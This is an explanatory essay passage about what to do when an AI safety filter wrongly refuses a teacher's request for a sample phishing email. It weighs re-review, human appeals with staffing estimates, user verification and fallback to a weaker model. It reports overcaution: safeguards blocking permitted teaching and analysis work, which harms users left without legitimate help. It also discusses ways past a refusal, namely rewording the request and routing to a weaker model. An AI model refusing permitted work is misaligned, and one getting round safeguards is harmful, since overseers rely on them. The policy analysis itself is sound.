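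A second automated review would help only if it had new information. OpenAI's system already consults a text-based reviewer before it withholds an answer, so sending the same conversation back would probably produce the same result. The teacher could add that the email is for a class and should come from an invented bank, with the warning signs marked. The reviewer can't check that the email is for a class, but it can check that the answer uses an invented bank and marks the signs. Such an email would be nearly as useful for the lesson and much less useful for fraud. The company could then allow the answer without deciding whether the teacher is honest.

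A human reviewer would be better at recognizing an ordinary lesson, but would probably reply after the lesson was over. Human review would need a fairly small staff, as long as few people ask for it. A service with 100 million exchanges a day and Anthropic's measured refusal rate of 0.05% would refuse 50,000 of them. If 2% of those users appealed and each appeal took six minutes, the work would take 100 hours a day, or about 14 full-time reviewers. Reviewing every refusal would take more than 700. A company could review appeals about live security incidents first, but attackers would soon claim to have one, so reviewers would need some evidence, such as a message from the affected organization's own account.

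Verification would have helped only if the teacher had applied the week before and the company had accepted teaching as a purpose. Even then, if applying takes two hours and each block wastes ten minutes, verification saves time only after twelve blocks. The malware analyst might reach that number within a week, but the teacher, who needs access only for an occasional lesson, might never reach it. The company would also still need to watch for misuse, because verifying the teacher's identity doesn't establish what will happen to the email.

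The weaker model is the best of these remedies for the teacher because it is quick and doesn't require anyone to read the conversation or check a passport. But it wouldn't correct the probe, which would still block the next teacher who asked for a phishing email. The company should therefore also ask the teacher whether a person may read the blocked request later.
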